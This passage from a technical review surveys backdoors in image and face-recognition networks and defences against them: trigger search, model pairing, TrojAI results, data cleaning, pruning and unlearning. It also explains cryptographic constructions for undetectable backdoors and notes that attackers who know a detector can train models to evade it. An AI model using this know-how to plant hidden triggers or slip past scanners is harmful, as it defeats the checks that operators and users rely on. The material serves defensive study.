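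The researchers think the false alarms reveal accidental weaknesses in the clean networks. They may well be right, and an operator might want to know about those weaknesses, but finding them doesn't help show whether somebody has tampered with the network. The search also couldn't identify make-up as a possible trigger unless someone had included it in the collection. The researchers pasted every object in digitally.

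### Comparing two face models

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* runs two face models from different suppliers side by side and checks whether they agree about each picture, instead of searching a model for a trigger. This method needs neither a list of classes nor access to the weights, but it can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. The paper lists ten earlier detection methods, including *Neural Cleanse*, and finds that only one had been evaluated on open-set tasks.

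Two models give the same face quite different embeddings, so the defender first has to translate between them:

e_translated = W · e₁ + c

Here e₁ is the first model's embedding, W is a matrix, and c is a list of numbers. Training adjusts W and c until the translated embedding points in the same direction as the second model's. About 13,000 face photographs without names were enough, and the training took seconds. This simple translation works because good face models arrange people in similar ways, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to another.

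Suppose the first model embeds Anna as (1, 0) and Ben as (0, 1), while the second embeds them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn translates the first model's embeddings into the second's. Without a trigger, Anna's translated embedding is (0, 1), which matches the second model's. If the first model has a backdoor that makes it identify Anna as Ben when she wears a trigger, it returns (0, 1) for her, which translates to (−1, 0). The second model still returns (0, 1), so the cosine between the two embeddings falls from 1 to 0.

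The researchers paired FaceNet with a second FaceNet or with an InsightFace model. The backdoors let one particular person pass as one particular victim when a checkerboard or a small square appeared on the face. The table pools their results for ten combinations of models and triggers, each with a backdoor in at least one of the two models.

| Clean pictures wrongly flagged | Triggered pictures missed, best pair | Average | Worst pair |
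|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.5% | 58.6% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 12.8% |

The method is useful only if the operator can tolerate frequent false alarms. At the 5% setting, someone who unlocked a phone 40 times a day would set off about two. The misses occurred partly because the backdoors were hard to train, especially with the small square, and some triggered faces had embeddings still far from the victim's. The researchers expect better backdoors to be easier to detect, but they haven't tested this.

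An alarm doesn't show which of the two models has a backdoor. Pairing still worked when both models had backdoors, as long as the backdoors were different. If an attacker planted the same backdoor in both, with the same trigger and the same people, the models would agree.

### The TrojAI programme

Most of these studies tested a detector on backdoors that the detector's own designers had planted. TrojAI, a programme funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, used separate teams instead. From 2020, test teams trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing research teams, who had not seen the test models, submitted programs to tell the two kinds apart. The vision rounds covered image classification and object detection, so they provide only indirect evidence about open-set face recognition.

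*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion, the report's name for searches like *Neural Cleanse*, was arguably the most successful in the competitions, but it takes a lot of computing. Weight analysis looks for odd statistics in the weights and needs no pictures. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has many clean and backdoored examples to learn from.

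One form of weight analysis adds up the weights leading to each class in the last layer. A backdoor's target has to accept the features of any picture that carries the trigger, so it tends to collect unusually large positive weights. The defender can check the largest sum with Dixon's Q test:

Q = gap between the largest value and the next / range of all the values

For sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, Q is 1.8 / 2.1, or 0.86. This exceeds 0.71, the usual 95% limit for five values, so the last class is suspect. The check also needs a layer with one row per class, which an open-set extractor no longer has.

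Several teams tried to make the search faster. K-Arm keeps returning to the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest, rather than finishing one class before starting the next. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors are harder to scan because they report many boxes per picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN concentrates on the most promising boxes and needed a few hundred seconds. Its average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for the other methods tested.

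Other methods search for triggers that a pixel mask can't describe. FeatureRE looks for the trigger's effect on the network's features. UNICORN also searches over ways of transforming the picture, for instance into frequencies, where a faint wave might become a small change. For vision-language models, TIJO searches for an image trigger and a text trigger together, because some backdoors respond only when both are present. It raised the score for telling backdoored models from clean ones from 0.6 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing.

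Whole-image triggers were still difficult to recover. Researchers in the programme entered a competition to recover 16 triggers, some known and some secret, from one classifier and make them recognisable to people. Survey participants picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They recognised a recovered clownfish patch 92% of the time and a smiley face 82%, but a strawberry patch only 17%. For four triggers that changed the texture of the whole picture, they were right between 5% and 27% of the time. The researchers had designed their method for patches, but most other entrants also did badly on textures.

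Reese and colleagues found that clean models contain weaknesses nobody planted, which they call natural trojans. These are closely related to adversarial patches, so a search for a small pattern that forces one answer can succeed on a clean model for the same reason the toaster sticker works. In object detectors, such patches could succeed more than half the time, while a search for a real trigger sometimes recovered one that worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

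A method called Ex-Ray tries to tell planted triggers from natural patterns that have the same effect. If a pattern makes the model label pictures of Ben as "Maria", Ex-Ray checks which internal features the pattern changes. If these are largely the features that distinguish Ben from Maria, such as the shape of the nose, the pattern is probably natural. If they have little to do with either face, somebody may have planted it. Adding Ex-Ray improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

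The competition results may overstate how well the detectors would do elsewhere. Many teams tuned their detectors to each round, and changes in how the suspect models were trained, such as a different learning rate, could make the detectors less reliable. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team. Anyone who knows which detector a customer will use can train a model to evade it.

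### What cryptography allows an attacker to hide

All of these detectors look for a side effect of the backdoor, such as a small mask or a large row of weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that leaves no side effect a defender could feasibly find. The proofs assume that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

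The most general construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats one part of the input as a signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. A defender who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original. This holds for any model if secure signatures exist. Someone who could read the network might still notice the added component.

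Unlike a printed square of noise, the trigger here can't be copied from one picture to another, because each picture needs its own signature. Photographing the pattern would also ruin it, since a single wrong digit normally makes a signature invalid.

A second construction withstands a defender who can read every weight and all the training data, but it covers a much simpler kind of model. In one version, the model computes

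F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) )

and answers "yes" if F is positive and "no" if it is negative. The trainer draws the directions gᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret pattern s, then draws the directions so that every gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input shifts each cosine by half a turn:

cos( 2π( u + ½ ) ) = −cos( 2πu )

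Every term changes sign, so F does too, and the answer flips. The attacker doesn't tamper with the training data or the training procedure. No efficient test can distinguish the doctored directions from random ones if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Its hardness follows from the presumed difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple network with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption.

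These theorems rule out an efficient detector that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Someone who slips stamped photographs into a training set doesn't choose the model's random numbers or build a signature check into it. *Neural Cleanse* found backdoors made by stamping. The second construction also doesn't apply directly to deep face recognition networks, in which training changes all the layers.

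### When detection is possible

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test between "clean" and "backdoored". It proves that no test can work against every attacker without assuming something about the attack, unless the number of possible inputs is very small. Faster computers wouldn't help, because the defender lacks the necessary information. *Neural Cleanse* avoids this limit by assuming that the trigger is small, and it fails when that assumption is wrong.

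*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker changes a model's answer on one trigger input and leaves nearly all other answers alone. The defender receives the model and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The paper identifies conditions under which the defender can win.

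If the model belongs to a class that a program can learn efficiently from examples, the defender can also detect the trigger efficiently. The defender trains a fresh model on the suspect model's outputs for ordinary inputs, then compares the two models on the suspect input. Those training examples almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the fresh model gives the answer an untampered model would give. Model pairing does something similar with two face models. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, an attacker can scramble the code of sufficiently general programs so thoroughly that no efficient defence exists.

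The positive result applies only when the trigger is a randomly chosen input, so it does not cover an attacker who deliberately picks one, such as a particular pair of sunglasses.

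## Removing a backdoor: cleaning the data and repairing the model

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without first proving that the model has one. A defender who still has the training data can remove the poisoned pictures before training the final network. If only the finished network is available, the defender has to repair it by changing its weights.

### Why poisoned pictures stand apart

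When an attacker relabels poisoned pictures as "Maria", that class contains many photographs of Maria and some of other people with the trigger. The pixels in both groups vary too much for a simple test to separate them, but the groups differ more clearly in the features that a trained network computes. The trigger alone predicts the label, so training strengthens the features that respond to it.

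Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this difference to clean a training set. They train a network on the suspect data and then find, for each class, the direction in which the features vary most. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned average lies a distance d from the clean one, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. Suppose the features of each group have a variance of 1 in every direction, 5% of the pictures are poisoned, and d is 12. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 144, or 6.84, so the features vary far more along this line than in any other direction. Each picture then gets a score:

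τᵢ = ( (hᵢ − h̄) · v )²

Here hᵢ is the list of features for picture i, h̄ is the class average, and v is the direction of greatest variation, scaled to length 1. In the example, poisoned pictures score about 131 on average and clean ones about 1.4.

The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures from every class and retrains the network from scratch. This needs no trusted pictures, but the defender has to estimate the largest number that could be poisoned and remove 1.5 times that many from each class. The supporting proof requires d² to be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The gap d must therefore be at least about 11 standard deviations at 5% poisoning and 24 at 1%, so a small amount of poison may be harder to find.

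Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. The table shows some of the results, including two attacks whose trigger was a single pixel. The last column gives the share of triggered pictures that a network trained only on clean data assigned to the target class.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures added | Success before | Poisoned pictures left | Success after | Clean network |
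|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane as bird, one pixel | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Aeroplane as bird, one pixel | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Car as cat, one pixel | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car as cat, one pixel | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Target deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Target frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%, although the method removes many clean pictures. When 250 pictures are poisoned, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed pictures are clean.

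The 57 poisoned pictures left in the first row were too few to keep the backdoor working, but a backdoor in a face extractor may need only a small proportion of poisoned pictures. Le Roux and colleagues found that 500 per million were enough, so if an attacker added 5,000 per million and the defender removed 90% of them, the backdoor would probably survive.

The method also assumes that poisoned pictures are a minority of their class. In the attack by Le Roux and colleagues, all the poisoned pictures carry the label of one identity, which may have only 100 genuine photographs. If 500 poisoned pictures had that label, the genuine ones would be the outliers.

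*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack in which the poisoned pictures look like the target class and never show the trigger. The researchers applied the defence to only the poisoned class, where 100 of the 800 pictures were poisoned, and used it to flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned pictures, and in the best case it flagged almost half. The features of the poisoned pictures hardly differed from those of the clean ones.

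Researchers still use the score. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) flags pictures that score well above their class average, instead of removing a fixed number.

### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) sorts the pictures into groups instead of scoring them one by one. The network may answer "speed limit" for both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker, but it reaches that answer differently for the stop sign, by detecting features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

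The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activity of its last hidden layer for every picture, and reduces each record to ten numbers. A standard clustering program then splits each class into two groups. It always produces two, even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three:

- Train a new network without one group, then let it classify that group. If the pictures are clean, most should still get their own label. If they are poisoned, most should get the label of the class they came from.
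- Compare the sizes. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, though some split 70 to 30, while a poisoned group is usually much smaller than the other.
- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups separate. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11.

The first test was the most reliable, but it requires training another network. In the other two, clean and poisoned classes can give similar or overlapping results.

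When 10% of a collection of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of pictures in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, the clustering made no mistakes, even when a class combined several kinds of sign and the poison came from two other classes.

Subtler triggers are harder to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering can't separate poisoned pictures from clean ones well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues' score still found most of the poisoned pictures in that case. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette score on patterns that exploit weaknesses in unpoisoned models. Sets containing these patterns often scored no higher than clean sets.

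### Adding noise to suspect faces

Deleting suspect pictures can hurt a face model trained on few photographs of each person. BA-BAM, the method in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022), therefore keeps those pictures but blurs their content with random noise. It was designed for the hidden-trigger attack that spectral signatures mostly missed.

A separate network first decides whether each training picture is poisoned. Zelenkova and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 poisoned face pictures and a similar number of clean ones, and it was more than 99% accurate on new pictures made the same way. BA-BAM then adds noise to the flagged pictures in proportion to their distance from the average picture of the class:

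noise scale = (distance from the average / largest distance in the class) / ε

In this formula, ε controls the noise, not the share of poisoned pictures. At the recommended setting of 0.01, the picture farthest from the average gets noise with a scale of 100, and a picture half as far away gets noise with a scale of 50. A clean picture flagged by mistake will usually lie closer to the average, so it should lose less detail.

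The test used photographs of 12 public figures. Colin Powell's photographs represented an attacker who wanted to pass as George W. Bush. On AlexNet, an older classifier, the attack succeeded every time without the defence and at most 20% of the time with it. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4%.

The remaining 20% may not come from the backdoor, so BA-BAM may have removed the whole effect of the poison. Even networks trained on clean data accepted photographs of Powell without any trigger as Bush 21% to 31% of the time. A face recognition lock that accepts the wrong person that often is still of little use.

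Zelenkova and colleagues chose AlexNet because it was especially vulnerable. The same attack, with no defence, succeeded only 5.6% of the time on a fully retrained ResNet and 8.0% on a VGG network, and both were more accurate than AlexNet. In this experiment, choosing a different network would have protected the operator better than BA-BAM did. The detector was also trained and tested on the same kind of poison, so the results don't show how well it would detect stamped glasses or make-up.

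### Dropping the identities learned fastest

The defences described so far sort the data by class or look for signs of tampering in each picture. Le Roux and colleagues instead track how quickly an open-set extractor learns each identity. They noticed that triggered faces usually start to match one another sooner than ordinary photographs of the same person. A fixed pattern is probably easier to learn than a face that changes with age, pose and light.

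Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, uses the temporary layer that assigns training pictures to identities:

1. For each picture in a batch, the program checks whether the network predicts the right identity, and adds the result to a tally for that identity.
2. At batch 500, it calculates the share of correct predictions for every identity and deletes the one with the highest share from the training data.
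3. It resets the tallies to zero and continues training as usual.
4. It deletes another identity every 500 batches until ten are gone, which happens at batch 5,000.

(The printed pseudocode says "arg min", which would delete the worst-predicted identity. The text and the comment above that step make clear that the program should delete the best-predicted one.)

Suppose that between two deletions the network processes 250 pictures labelled with the poisoned identity and gets 225 right, or 90%. If it gets no more than 40% right for any other identity, the defender deletes the poisoned identity next. The defender doesn't need trusted pictures or need to know what the trigger looks like.

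Le Roux and colleagues tried this on five extractor designs. The attack success rate rose early in training, then fell to zero on all five by batch 3,000. If only one identity was poisoned, at least nine of the ten deletions removed innocent people's pictures, which is a small loss in a collection with thousands of identities. The researchers describe final accuracy as on par with normal training but give no table of the final figures.

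The defence depends on training from scratch. An engineer who adapts an existing extractor starts with a network that already recognises many identities, so a poisoned identity may not stand out. An attacker could also spread the poisoned data over many labels, as in the master-key experiments with shuffled labels, so that deleting ten identities would remove only a little of it.

### Repairing a network after training

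Someone who buys a finished network may never see its training data. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the network a little more on clean pictures. Fine-tuning can fail because clean pictures don't activate the trigger feature (h in the example with Ben and Maria), so its weight w doesn't change.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes such features before fine-tuning the network. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, measures how active each neuron is, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy falls too far. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. In the example, deleting h brings Maria's score for a triggered photograph of Ben back down from 14 to 2, below Ben's 9.

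An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that also respond to clean pictures, so pruning leaves them in place. But because those neurons respond to clean pictures, fine-tuning can change them. Fine-tuning alone worked about as well as fine-pruning against this attacker, but the defender doesn't know which attack was used, so it makes sense to both prune and fine-tune.

Fine-pruning eliminated most of the targeted backdoors, which force one chosen answer. In some cases it reduced attack success to 0% while lowering accuracy by only 0.4%. It worked less well against a traffic-sign backdoor meant to cause any wrong answer. Attack success fell from 99% to 29% against an ordinary attacker, and from 90% to 37% against one who expected pruning.

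The defender needs trusted pictures both to find the inactive neurons and to retrain the rest. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues point out that these pictures can be expensive to collect and check. An earlier group of defences needed 10,000 to 60,000 of them just for handwritten digits. A trigger that people wear, such as glasses, may also be harder to prune than a noise square, because the neurons that respond to glasses are active whenever an ordinary person wears them.

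If the defender has reconstructed the trigger, a more direct repair is unlearning, one of the methods proposed by Wang and colleagues. The defender stamps the recovered pattern on clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and trains on both versions:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) + Σ ℓ( f( (1 − m) · x + m · Δ; θ ), y )

Here m and Δ are the recovered mask and pattern. With the trigger on Ben's photograph, h is 1 and the network outputs "Maria", so the loss on the correct answer is about 5. Gradient descent on this loss lowers w, which training on clean pictures could not do. If the search recovers a pattern that activates only some of the features that the real trigger uses, the rest of the backdoor may remain.

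A defender who has found the poisoned pictures can do something similar without reconstructing anything. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues restored the original labels of such pictures and trained the network on them until it converged. On the digits, with 33% of the data poisoned, this took 14 passes through the relabelled pictures, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. The error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to at most 1.6%.

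### Removal without detection

A defender can use fine-pruning without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. University of Idaho's *Lecture 9 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) calls this blind removal. But it isn't guaranteed to work, and no efficient test can detect the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes remove even those. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

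The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and calculates:

C(x, y) = P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

For 7 + 5 with u = 60, working modulo 100, the first call gives 67 and the second gives 45, because 5 − 60 = −55, which is equivalent to 45. The last call adds 67 and 45 to get 112, which reduces to 12. An attacker who had tampered with the answer to 7 + 5 would gain nothing, because the defender never asks for that sum directly. If the three calls fail independently, all of them are right 61% of the time. After 101 repetitions with different values of u, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

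Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same principle to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender runs the model on random inputs related to the suspect input, rather than on the suspect input itself, and computes the answer from the outputs. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, on which the model is usually right, so a trigger in the original input has little effect. For another class of functions, which includes small decision trees, the defender can produce a whole clean model. Neither method requires access to the model's weights.

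Here the attacker may choose the trigger deliberately, unlike in the positive result of Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, but the defender must know something about the true relation between inputs and answers. These proofs don't cover face recognition, because no simple formula linking pixels to a person's identity is known. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

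Randomised smoothing, which runs the model on slightly noisy copies of the same picture, can help against adversarial examples. It is not a substitute for removing a backdoor, because someone who plants one can make the model give the wrong answer for all those copies too.

### Checking a repair when the trigger is unknown

Researchers can measure how often an attack still works after a repair because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, and good accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, since the network was also accurate on them before the repair.

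The operator can collect indirect evidence of whether the repair worked. They can repeat the search for a small trigger and check whether the unusually small mask has gone, but this misses the same cases as the first search, such as whole-image triggers and backdoors in open-set extractors. They can also compare the repaired network's outputs with those of an independently trained network, although the two will disagree only if the test images contain the trigger.

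The operator could also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the network, apply the same repair, and measure how often the known trigger still works. The baseline is the rate for a clean network, not zero. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, triggered pictures still got the target label 8.3% of the time after the repair, compared with 8.0% for a network trained without the poisoned data. A good result would show that the repair works on backdoors of that kind, but the real one might use a larger trigger or different neurons.

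An operator who needs more certainty can discard the network and train a new one from random weights on trusted data. The training program must also be trustworthy, because whoever controls it can plant a backdoor without changing the data.

Verifying that the data is clean takes most of the effort. Looking at a billion pictures for one second each would take nearly 32 years without a break, and a clean-label attack is designed to pass that inspection. Operators would have to rely on records of where each picture came from, or use a smaller collection and accept a less accurate network.

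A new extractor also makes the old enrolment records useless, because two networks give the same face different embeddings. The operator can recompute the records from stored photographs, if there are any. Otherwise every user has to enrol again.
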